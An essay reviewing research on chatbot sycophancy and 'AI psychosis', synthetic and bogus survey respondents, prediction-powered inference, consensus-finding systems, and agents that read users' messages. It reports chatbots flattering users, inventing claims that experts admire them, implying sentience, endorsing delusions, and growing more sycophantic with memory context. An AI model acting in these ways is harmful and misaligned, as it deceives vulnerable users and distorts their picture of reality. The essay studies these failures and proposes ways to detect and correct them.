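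Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the order of messages can't prove cause and effect. If a user and a chatbot discuss one strange theory for hours, the topic alone could explain why endorsements cluster. The labelling may also exaggerate the clustering, because the language model that labelled each message also read the three before it.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These findings support Osler's view that chatbots act as apparent companions, at least for the users in this study.

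In about 7,500 of the roughly 210,000 chatbot messages in the logs (3.6%), the chatbot claimed that other people admired or respected the user. One chatbot predicted that the user would be interviewed, monitored, "eventually trusted" and then "probably heavily recruited". A chatbot had no way of knowing about any admiration unless the user had already reported it, so the chatbots probably invented most of this public opinion. Such claims may do more harm than ordinary flattery, because someone who thinks that experts already admire her theory has less reason to show it to them.

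These percentages are all rough because a language model did the counting. On a sample of messages, its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement 77.9% of the time, and its accuracy varied a lot between kinds of content.

### Illness, or a drift from a shared world

People who donate their logs to a study of harm are not typical users. Without logs from a comparison group, nobody can tell whether chatbots make as many grandiose claims to people who dismiss such claims. Moore and colleagues warn that the behaviours they counted also occur in harmless conversations.

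Many of the people affected may also have been ill or vulnerable beforehand. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be higher for isolated people and for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. But illness and loneliness may also lead people to spend more time with chatbots, so heavy use would correlate with illness even if chatbots did no harm.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) adds that if chatbots could easily cause psychosis in healthy people, there would be far more cases, given how many people use them. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases. The argument makes a large effect unlikely, but a slight increase in a rare illness would be hard to notice without good health statistics.

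Nielsen and Osler also object to the name "AI psychosis". People use it for everything from a worsening of an existing illness to falling in love with a chatbot, which may be unwise but isn't necessarily psychotic. Delusions have long featured the technology of their time, so delusions about chatbots aren't a new kind. In 1810, a doctor described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an air loom was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler are equally doubtful about *folie à deux*, the old psychiatric term for a delusion that passes from one person to another, which Dohnány and colleagues borrow for users and chatbots. The chatbot isn't ill, so it has no delusion to pass on. Nielsen and Osler concede that an alarming name may help put pressure on companies.

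Nielsen and Osler propose the term "existential drift" for a gradual change in what a person experiences as real and ordinary. Her friends have their own perspectives, so they sometimes correct or resist hers. A chatbot has no independent perspective, but its agreement can make her feel that she still shares a world with somebody. She may notice that she is growing apart from other people, or the chatbot's agreement may hide this from her. Unlike a cult member, who belongs to a real community with strange beliefs, she is alone. Nielsen and Osler say that the idea is speculative, and that drift may contribute to psychosis, but usually only alongside other causes.

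Existential drift would be hard to measure, but researchers could test part of it. They could regularly ask heavy chatbot users how many of their friends share one of their views, and then ask the friends. If the users were drifting without noticing, they would increasingly overestimate how many friends agreed with them. The men in Riyadh made the opposite mistake, underestimating how many others shared their view of working wives.

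### One conversation in 1,300

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, gives the best estimate of how common serious cases are. It automatically classified about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential for reality distortion, meaning that they risked giving the user a false picture of reality. About 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) contained evidence that this had happened.

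*Who's in Charge?* calculates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential. This estimate assumes that the chatbot's users and replies resemble Claude's. We can't tell from it how many people are affected, because heavy users may account for many of the conversations. The 19 people in the chat-log studies had about 250 conversations each.

Users' ratings are unlikely to expose the problem. According to *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, The Decoder's article about the study, Claude endorsed speculative theories with words like "CONFIRMED" and "EXACTLY". Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably, but those who had acted against their own values or judgement on Claude's advice gave below-average ratings, and some expressed regret. A company that trains its models on such ratings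 could reward them for distorting users' view of reality.

The classification, like the grading in Anthropic's study of personal guidance, relied on users' one-sided accounts. The 0.048% therefore probably consists mostly of beliefs that are implausible on their face, such as the belief that one has received messages from another universe. A user who wrongly concludes that her sister has always resented her would be much harder to detect, and such mistakes may be far more common.

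## Giving models access to public opinion and norms

The chatbots that told users how much experts admired them had no information about what those experts thought. Better information about other people would let a chatbot compare what a user believes others think with what those people say, though it wouldn't cure every delusion. Developers can add this information through training, have the chatbot look it up when a user asks, or collect it from a new group of people.

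### Training on 3,229 poll questions

Ordinary training text rarely shows how many people share an opinion or which groups they belong to. Survey results show both, so some researchers continue a model's training on them. For *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) collected 3,229 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 randomly selected Americans. They recorded how the answers to each question were distributed in 22 groups, such as Southerners or people who hadn't finished high school, which produced about 70,000 distributions.

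During training, the model receives a question and the name of a group, and gives a probability for each answer. If *h*(*a*) is the share of the group that chose answer *a*, and *m*(*a*) is the model's probability for it, training tries to minimise

Σ *h*(*a*) ln(*h*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)),

summed over the answers and averaged over questions and groups. The sum is zero when the model matches the survey exactly, and large when the model gives a very low probability to an answer that many people chose. Suppose a group splits 60% to 40%. A model that predicts 70% and 30% gets a penalty of 0.02, while one that predicts 99% and 1% gets 1.18, although both have the right majority. This discourages the near-certainty that Santurkar and colleagues found in a post-trained model's answers about President Biden.

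Suh and colleagues tested four models on Santurkar and colleagues' questions, which they had kept out of the training data, and scored the answers with the same distance measure. For the largest model, Llama-3-70B, training reduced the distance from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.178, and chance variation in the survey itself accounts for about 0.031. Training removed about 40% of the error beyond this chance variation. On 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, it removed about half.

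The improvement also extended to groups missing from the training data. A smaller model never trained on results by age improved almost as much for age groups as for the groups it had been trained on. The model might just have become better at predicting Americans in general, so Suh and colleagues checked whether naming a group in the prompt mattered. After training, but not before, the model's answers for one level of education were closer to those of people with similar education than to everyone else's.

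A smaller independent test was less encouraging. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, trained models on the same dataset and tried them on two newer Pew questions. The estimated average answers were off by 45% and 33%, about the same as the 48% and 31% from describing each respondent in a prompt. Two questions are too few to settle the matter, and one of the averages counted "not sure" as a step beyond "much worse". But a model that does well on average across hundreds of questions can evidently still give an unusable answer to a new one.

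The training objective also affects how well a model reproduces the spread of human answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) trained models to predict individuals' answers to the World Values Survey in 12 countries. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9%, but reduced the spread of its answers from 64% to 50% of the human spread, and to only 11% in Nigeria. A model trained to predict one person's answer does well by giving the most common one, which would have been right 52.6% of the time here. Training on the whole distribution of answers, as Suh and colleagues did, avoids that incentive, though they tested only American groups.

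Training a model on survey data can also damage its other abilities. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small model on poll questions and found that the benefit for other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training questions. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability. It may therefore be better to keep the survey model separate and have an ordinary chatbot query it.

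### Looking up a poll

Training a model on old surveys doesn't give it information about what people think now. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared six models' estimates with surveys from different years and found that the models presented changing attitudes as largely static. Naming the year in the prompt didn't reliably help. A chatbot that can search for a current poll doesn't need to estimate the result.

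Along with a poll's percentage, a model needs to report when the pollster asked the question, how the question was worded, which population the poll covered, how the pollster found the respondents, how many had no opinion, and how large the error might be. Any of these can change what the figure means. For example, Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Can Help Fix Polling* reports that Americans are more likely to support "military action" in Iran than the "war" there.

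How a poll recruits its respondents can matter even more. In December 2023, a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. This was an opt-in poll, whose respondents had signed up to take surveys for small rewards. When Pew asked a randomly recruited sample, the figure was 3%, as Keeter (2024) reports in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. A chatbot that found only the first poll would badly mislead its user, even though it quoted a real source.

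For a random sample of *n* people, pollsters usually give a margin of error of 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving an answer. With 1,000 people evenly split, the margin is 3.1 points. If only 150 of them are under 30, the margin for young people is 8 points, so a chatbot that quotes the national margin for them overstates the poll's precision. The formula covers only chance error. Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, urges pollsters to explain the other sources of error. His example is a Senate primary in New Hampshire, which Chris Pappas won by 32 points after one poll had put him ahead by 13.

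Accurate polls can still mislead if a chatbot chooses them to please the user. Someone who opposes the war in Iran might get a poll with "war" in the question, while someone who supports it might get one with "military action". In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, evidence selected this way misled the simulated user even though every item was true. A fixed rule would help, such as reporting all the good recent polls on a question, including those with different wording.

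Researchers could test chatbots on questions where they have already identified good and bad polls. They would check the chatbot's figure and each of the details listed above, then see whether the answer changed when the user stated an opinion first. Verasight's silicon samples give some reason to expect problems, since their agents treated an estimate of national opinion as an instruction to agree with it.

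### Correcting 58% with 400 people

When nobody has polled a question, a small new survey can correct a model's estimate. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains this method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model predicts answers for 5,000 people described in census records, and 58% of the predicted answers are yes. A pollster then interviews 400 other people. The model predicts that 57% of them will say yes, but only 50% do. The model's estimate for this group is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the population is 58 − 7 = 51%.

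In general, the estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃*<sub>*j*</sub>) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *f*(*X*<sub>*i*</sub>)).

The first term is the average of the model's predictions *f* for the *N* people in the large file. The second is the average difference between the *n* respondents' real answers *Y* and the model's predictions for them. The result differs from the 50% in the survey because the model predicts a slightly lower share of yes answers for the 400 than for the 5,000. This suggests that the 400 happen to include slightly too few people likely to say yes.

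If the model were 20 points too high for everyone, the correction would remove all 20. But this works only if the 400 are a random sample of the population that the 5,000 records describe, or if weighting makes the two groups comparable. Researchers must also record people's traits the same way for both groups and use the same model and prompt. They can't have trained the model on the 400 answers, because its errors would then look too small. The method doesn't correct for people who answer dishonestly or refuse to take part.

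An estimate that is right on average may still be imprecise. If the two groups are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*.

The 400 interviews alone would have a standard error of 2.5 points. Suppose the model predicts a yes or a no for each person, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the real answers. The differences *Y* − *f* then vary more than the answers themselves, which raises the standard error to 3.0 points, so the pollster would have done better to use only the interviews.

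Researchers can avoid this by multiplying every prediction by a number *λ* between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the variance. In this example, the best value is about 0.28. The estimate becomes 0.28 × 58 + (50 − 0.28 × 57), or 50.3%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. That is about as precise as interviewing 436 people without a model.

Real gains have been similarly small. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers to correct several kinds of model estimates, which reduced the average error from 35–86% to 3–5%. Most of this improvement came from the human answers, since a random sample is right on average without a model. With the best *λ*, the models added as much precision, on average, as surveying 1% to 7% more people. Without *λ*, they made the estimates much less precise. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of the available human answers to correct the estimates rather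 than to train the model.

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions about opinions and health from two large American surveys. For estimating averages, using the best language models was equivalent to adding less than 3% more respondents, compared with 7% to 12% for ordinary statistical models trained on survey data. On the General Social Survey, which had 3,544 respondents, a 2.8% gain would still save the cost of about 100 interviews. Language models may be more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. In predicting how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers.

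A correction for the whole population may be wrong for groups within it. Suppose a model's estimate is 12 points too high for Republicans and 2 points too high for Democrats, and the two groups are equally large. Subtracting the average error of 7 points leaves the estimate 5 points too high for Republicans and 5 points too low for Democrats. Each group needs its own correction, which requires enough respondents from that group to calculate it.

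The same approach could help with norms. Models couldn't distinguish Algerian from Saudi norms even when prompted in Arabic, but surveying a few hundred people in each country would show which of the models' estimates are too low or too high. Combining human and model estimates has worked better than using either alone for everyday norms in the United States.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

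In Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X looks for notes that are accepted by people who usually disagree with each other, because if it published whichever notes had the most support, the larger political camp could publish whatever suited it.

Wojcik and colleagues described the solution in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's original title. Imagine a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, in which most cells are empty because nobody rates every note. The algorithm predicts the rating that rater *u* would give note *n* as

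*r̂*<sub>*un*</sub> = *μ* + *i*<sub>*u*</sub> + *i*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*<sub>*u*</sub>*f*<sub>*n*</sub>.

Here *μ* is a general baseline, *i*<sub>*u*</sub> measures how generous the rater is, and *i*<sub>*n*</sub> measures how helpful raters find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's and the note's positions on the same scale, so the predicted rating is higher when both are on the same side. The algorithm infers all of these values from the ratings, without anyone labelling the sides, by minimising the squared errors of its predictions with a penalty on large values. The penalty is heavier on *i*<sub>*n*</sub> than on the positions, so where possible the algorithm attributes support to a viewpoint shared by the rater and the note. In the original version, a note counted as helpful if *i*<sub>*n*</sub> was at least 0.40.

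Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, *μ* is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous, with half at +1 on the scale and half at −1. One note gets a rating of 1 from everyone on the first side and 0 from the rest. Ignoring the penalty, the model fits *i*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0.2 and *f*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0.5, so the note fails. Another note gets 0.8 from everyone, so the model fits *i*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0.5 and *f*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0, and the note passes. If nine tenths of the raters belong to the first side instead, the divisive note has the higher average rating, 0.9 against 0.8, but it still fails because its *i*<sub>*n*</sub> is still 0.2.

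A developer could collect ratings of a chatbot's answers in the same way and train it to prefer those that both sides find helpful. X partly combined the two technologies in July 2025, when it began letting AI systems propose notes, which people still rate.

But a high score doesn't establish national consensus, because the raters are volunteers and the score doesn't count how many people hold each view. A single scale can also miss divisions. If it mostly separates left from right, a note could pass even though religious people in both camps object to it. The two sides may also agree on something false.

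### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes can choose only among statements that people have already written, whereas the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. The members then criticise the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

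The second model is a kind of synthetic respondent, but its mistakes matter less than they would in a silicon sample because the real people then judge the statement.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. If three of five members rank one draft first, it beats every other draft by three votes to two and wins, however much the other two members dislike it. Community Notes would probably reject such a statement. In practice, the minority had some influence. Tessler and colleagues analyzed the texts and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's.

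The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Measured agreement within the groups was about 8 percentage points higher after the discussions. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, had similar results.

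A preference of 56% is only a little better than an even split, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a claim that was wrong. A statement that five people accept is good evidence of their views, but weak evidence of the country's. Even with a representative assembly, the result reflects what people think after discussing a question, and the rest of the public, who haven't discussed it, may think differently.

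One advantage of the Habermas Machine over a private chatbot is that everyone in the group reads the same statement and knows that the others have read it too. This could matter more than a persuasive argument where there is pluralistic ignorance.

### Public input into the rules

Companies have also asked the public how chatbots should behave. Learning what people approve of in a chatbot is different from teaching it what they think about immigration or party manners. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The project, called Collective Constitutional AI, then trained a model on the rules that won broad support.

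The voting platform, Polis, sorted participants into groups by how they voted, and the researchers looked for rules that every group supported. One way to measure this shared support is to multiply the groups' levels of support. A rule with 90% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.18, while one with 50% in both scores 0.25 and ranks higher, even though its average support is lower. About half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's rules emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The model trained on the public's rules was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories.

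OpenAI has tried something similar with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. After pilot studies with about 1,000 people, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with it; LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

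The participants were originally from more than 50 countries, an average of about 20 people per country. That is enough to reveal objections that OpenAI's staff hadn't thought of, but not to establish what people in any one country want. The company also decided which objections to accept, so participants could influence the rules but had no power to change them.

### Respondents who say they have been to space

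Surveys, corrections and public votes depend on real people giving honest answers. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) examined an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans from November 2024. Of the respondents, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a social network that Pew had invented, and 18% gave at least one impossible answer of this kind.

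Removing those respondents reduced the average distortion caused by choosing whichever answer came first, from 7 points to 3. A commercial screening service did almost as well but flagged nearly half the sample. Keeping only people who could be found on the voter rolls made the data worse, mainly because many honest people declined to give their names and addresses.

Screening out bogus respondents didn't always improve the survey's estimates. Before screening, the survey showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which Trump had won by about 2 points. After screening, it showed Harris ahead by between 3 and 7 points. The bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for Trump, probably because he won, and this hid a bias towards Harris among the genuine respondents. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a survey's respondents are real.

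About 1% of respondents gave written answers that were probably generated by AI, but Mercer warns that the study caught only the obvious ones. AI systems have also become much better at such tasks since 2024. According to *How AI can rig polls* (2025), a press release about research at Dartmouth College, AI-generated responses can now pass every quality check. Adding 10 to 52 of them, at five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 election.

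Random recruitment protects surveys well against automated respondents, because nobody can volunteer. Pew Research Center calculates that someone using five automated accounts to take opt-in surveys could earn $30,000 a month, while a member of its own panel, who can't open a second account, would earn about $22. But recruiting people by post is slow and expensive, which is why researchers want to use fewer respondents.

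Fake answers are especially harmful when researchers use them to correct a model. Suppose that 20% of the 400 people in the earlier example are AI agents, and that 57% of these agents say yes, as the model predicts. The survey result then rises from 50% to 51.4%, and the corrected estimate from 51% to 52.4%. The model looks more accurate than it is because researchers are partly comparing it with other models.

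In *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI is changing every stage of survey research unusually quickly, and that synthetic respondents are a real risk to the field. But they point out that survey researchers have adapted to new technology many times before, and see this as a reason for caution rather than alarm. The small gains from prediction-powered inference support their view in one respect, since even with a useful model, a survey needs nearly as many human respondents as it would without one.

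### Which public

Even a perfect survey may not be an independent check on a chatbot if the people surveyed have been talking to it. Suppose half a country supports a policy, but a popular chatbot says that 58% do. If this persuades 2% of the population to switch from opposing the policy to supporting it, the next survey will find 52% in favour. The chatbot's error will have shrunk from 8 points to 6, although nobody has improved the chatbot. The survey would accurately measure what people now think, but not what they would have thought without the chatbot. Some influence is plausible, because people in Chen and colleagues' experiment revised their moral judgements after learning how many others agreed with them. The experiment doesn't establish how much chatbots influence opinion across a whole country, but researchers could investigate this by giving some people accurate figures and others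 none, then following both groups over time.

Someone also has to decide whose opinions count. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 30% in another support a rule for chatbots, and the first country has four times as many people. Support is 70% if every person counts equally and 55% if every country does. If most of the chatbot's users live in the second country, support among users could be below half. Each figure is a reasonable measure of support, and data can't show which of them a company should follow.

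When a chatbot reports opinions or norms, the right population to report on depends on what the user wants to do. A campaigner in Riyadh may want to know how many Saudi men approve of women working outside the home. A woman deciding whether to apply for a job may care much more about the opinions of her husband and neighbours, which she can't get from a national survey.

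## Giving models evidence about a user's own life

A woman who wonders what her husband would think of her taking a job might find a clue in his text messages, which some chatbots can now read. Osler argued in 2025 that chatbots have to build on what users tell them, partly because much of daily life leaves no record. AI companies have since connected their products to many of the records that exist. How much these records help a chatbot check a user's story depends largely on who made them.

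### What the new assistants can read

Many chatbots now have a memory that carries details from one conversation into later ones. Some companies also offer agents, AI systems that can act for the user, for example by sending email. OpenAI introduced agents called dots in September 2026, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced in December that subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan could use them worldwide. A dot keeps working between conversations and uses the apps its owner connects. Meta launched a similar agent, Muse, in the United States in September. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* that Muse can connect to a user's email, calendar and health information.

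According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users could connect bank accounts, credit reports, email, calendars and health data to ChatGPT by the end of October, depending on their plan and country. On a Mac, one plugin can search the user's text messages, and another takes notes on what people say in meetings. A feature called Computer History, which is off by default, tracks how the user works on her computer.

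The companies mostly advertise these products for errands such as booking travel and disputing bills. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also written that everyone's agent will work "to improve your relationships" (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). To do that, an agent will need some idea of what happened between the people involved.

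### More of her words, or someone else's

Memory mostly gives a chatbot more of the user's own words. Suppose it has stored a user's accounts of ten quarrels with her partner, and she blamed him for eight. She may have caused half of the quarrels and blamed him for most of those too, or she may be honest and he was at fault in eight. If she is as slanted as the user in the earlier calculation, her next accusation should raise the probability that he was at fault only to 56%, but if she is honest, it should make his fault nearly certain. The chatbot can't tell which she is, because it never learned who was at fault in any of the quarrels.

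A user's earlier words are more useful if she wrote them before she had anything to gain. If she mentioned in March that she had promised to drive her sister to the airport, but says in May that she never did, the March remark is better evidence.

A record made by somebody else can contradict her more directly. Suppose she says that her partner never apologised, and the chatbot searches their messages and finds "I'm sorry about last night" from him. Her claim is then wrong, or at least needs explaining. Finding no apology is much weaker evidence, because he may have apologised in person. If the couple make half of their apologies by text, an empty search raises the probability that he didn't apologise from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. If they make 90% of their apologies by text, it rises to 91%. The archive may also be incomplete, because the user decides which accounts to connect and which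 messages to delete.

The partner could also give his own account, which would be independent of the user but not neutral. Suppose he slants his stories as much as the slanted narrator above slants hers. If each blames the other, the accusations cancel out and the chatbot's probability that he was at fault returns to 50%. If he admits fault instead, the odds that he was at fault triple, and that probability rises from 56% to 79%. Even when the accusations cancel out, his account should stop the chatbot from taking her side, and it may include facts she omitted.

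A user could get such an account by letting her partner type his version into the same conversation. Email may be another way. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that users can copy them in on messages. The other recipients would at least be able to see that the agent was copied in, whereas they can't see when it searches an inbox.

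Osler's example of the inheritance in her mother's Swiss vault is harder to settle than most quarrels because the person who knows the answer has a reason to hide it.

| Evidence | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter's earlier conversations | Whether her story has changed | Whether the inheritance exists |
| The daughter's email and bank accounts | Whether a lawyer has written to her about an estate | What her mother owns |
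| The mother's account | That the money exists, if she admits it | Whether a denial is true |

A denial from the mother would be almost no evidence that the vault doesn't exist. Suppose the chatbot thinks there is a 10% chance that it exists, and that the mother would certainly deny it if there were no vault and would deny it 90% of the time if there were one. Her denial lowers the probability only to 9.1%. A court that had dealt with the estate would be a better source, since it has no stake in the answer. Even a bank statement couldn't show whether the mother was hiding the money from her daughter or just keeping her finances private.

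The new products therefore considerably weaken Osler's argument for money, appointments and anything people put in writing. They weaken it much less for what people said to each other at home, and hardly at all for what they meant.

### Family photographs with the quarrels left out

Records can also lead a chatbot to doubt a truthful user. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, discusses the short videos that Apple's Photos app makes from a user's pictures. A video of family Christmases set to sentimental music can suggest a loving family even if the app left out the pictures with angry faces and nobody photographed the arguments. Osler worries that somebody who remembers an abusive relationship could lose confidence in her own memory when her phone shows the relationship as loving.

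A chatbot that searched a couple's messages could make the same mistake. If one partner is affectionate in writing and cruel in person, the messages make him look kinder than he is. A chatbot that treated them as a neutral record would side with him against his partner's accurate account. It should therefore treat friendly messages as weak evidence about behaviour that would rarely appear in writing.

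In other cases, the archive may give a more accurate picture of a user's life than she has at that moment. Osler cites the philosopher Anna Bortolan's suggestion that digital records can support people's sense of who they are during depression. A mood tracker might show someone that her earlier low periods passed within a few weeks. Those entries are also her own words, but they don't depend on her present mood, so she can check that mood against them. But Osler adds that years of sad diaries can make it harder for a person who has recovered to see herself as happy.

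### Chat histories and the question "Was I wrong?"

More information about a user can also make a model more likely to agree with her. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual chatbots. On average, each student sent 90 queries over ten different days, all in one continuous conversation.

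The researchers then took ten quarrels from r/AmItheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the narrator. They had ChatGPT rewrite each one so that any student could plausibly have asked about it, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". Five models answered without any context, with a student's whole chat history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history. GPT-4o judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong. If it didn't, the answer counted as sycophantic.

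| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The quarrels had nothing to do with the students' histories, which weakens the defence that someone who knows a person well may reasonably judge her more kindly. Jain and colleagues also asked the students how accurately Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini had described their personalities, and found no significant link between accuracy and sycophancy. Some models became more agreeable even when the context consisted of unrelated conversations that no student had taken part in (by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini), so context length alone seems to have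 some effect. The large effect of memory profiles may come partly from the prompt, which told the models to personalise their answers.

The same study found a different pattern in explanations of political topics, which the students rated for similarity to their own views. A chat history made no significant difference by itself, but when the model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved towards her views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

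The figures in the table are less certain than they look. Jain and colleagues used a regression that let the effect of context vary with gender and politics, so the changes strictly apply only to the eight students who were neither men nor liberals. The effect didn't differ significantly for the other students, but a study of 38 people could easily miss a difference. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The researchers also had to build their own memory profiles, because they couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots. All five models are now old. The newest, GPT-5.1, didn't become more sycophantic with either kind of user context, so the effect isn't inevitable.

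All of this context came from the user's side, so the study can't show whether a partner's messages would make a model more or less sycophantic. Researchers could test this by giving a model a user's account alone, then with her chat history, then with her partner's messages, and comparing each verdict with that of people who had read both sides.

### People who never agreed to take part

A chatbot can get independent evidence about a quarrel only by reading what other people wrote or recording what they said, and those people usually haven't agreed to it. A partner who texts the user may not expect her to give his message to a company's AI system. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International asks what happens to the data of a user's family and employer when an agent reads her email and calendar.

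According to Gear Live (2026), one of Meta's own examples has Muse organise a dinner and keep track of what each guest can't eat. This is considerate, but even such an ordinary errand can give Meta information about a guest's religion or illness.

The companies' safeguards mainly protect the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Meta runs each person's agent on a separate virtual machine and has promised to keep conversations away from advertising. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can also limit a permission to one task, service or period. A user could intrude less on others by letting the agent search one conversation for one fact, rather than her whole inbox. But none of these measures requires the consent of the people whose messages the agent reads.

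Users' own consent can also be weak. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests without thinking. OpenAI says more than 70% of people who connect health data let ChatGPT use it without asking each time. *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by the American privacy group EPIC, warns that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest. A group of states led by Montana is investigating Muse, amid worries that it reads emails and texts without permission, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*.

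Protecting people's privacy can make a model's evidence harder to check. ChatGPT's meeting plugin deletes the audio once its notes are ready. That protects the people in the room, but if one of them later disputes the notes, nobody can replay what she said. The remaining record is the model's summary, which may misinterpret the conversation. Keeping everything would make checking easier but would amount to surveillance. In August, Tech Brew's *The AI privacy problem we’re opting into* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought a successor to ChatGPT could be watching a user's computer all the time within six months. If people knew that a chatbot might later use their messages as evidence, they might also write more carefully and reveal less.

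### What a chatbot can do with one side

A chatbot can improve its advice without reading anyone's messages, most simply by asking about what the user left out. Suppose a user says her sister walked out of dinner, and there is a 50% chance that the user provoked her. If she did, she would mention it unprompted only 10% of the time, but would admit it 60% of the time if asked. When she doesn't mention a provocation, the probability that there was one falls only to 47%. When the chatbot asks "What did you say just before she left?" and the user describes nothing unkind, it falls to 29%. The question helps because the user would have to lie to hide a provocation, and people probably omit things more readily than they lie. Asking "Was she being unfair?" would only get the user's opinion again.

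Asking how the sister would describe the dinner could also remind the user of something she had ignored. Cheng and colleagues' test of opposite perspectives is only indirect evidence for this, because it changed GPT-4o's answers, not a user's.

When the user can't or won't supply a missing fact, the chatbot can say how its verdict depends on that fact: "If nothing happened before she left, it was rude to go without saying goodbye. If you had just made fun of her job, I can see why she did." Models estimate everyday American norms well, so each half of the answer may be reliable even though the chatbot can't tell which half applies. Jain and colleagues similarly propose that models asked "Was I in the wrong?" explain the case for both "yes" and "no", but they didn't test this.

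A conditional verdict can fail if the user picks the half that suits her. It works best when the condition is something she can remember or find out. A condition like "if she meant to hurt you" doesn't help, because the user may have no way to find out. The chatbot should also say plainly that it has heard only one side.

Researchers could test both methods on forum posts in which a commenter asked for a missing fact and the narrator supplied it. They would remove the fact, see whether a model asked for it, and check whether the half of the model's verdict that applied to the real facts agreed with the forum's final judgement. This test would reward models for identifying missing facts, whereas Anthropic's retraining relied on graders who saw only the user's account.

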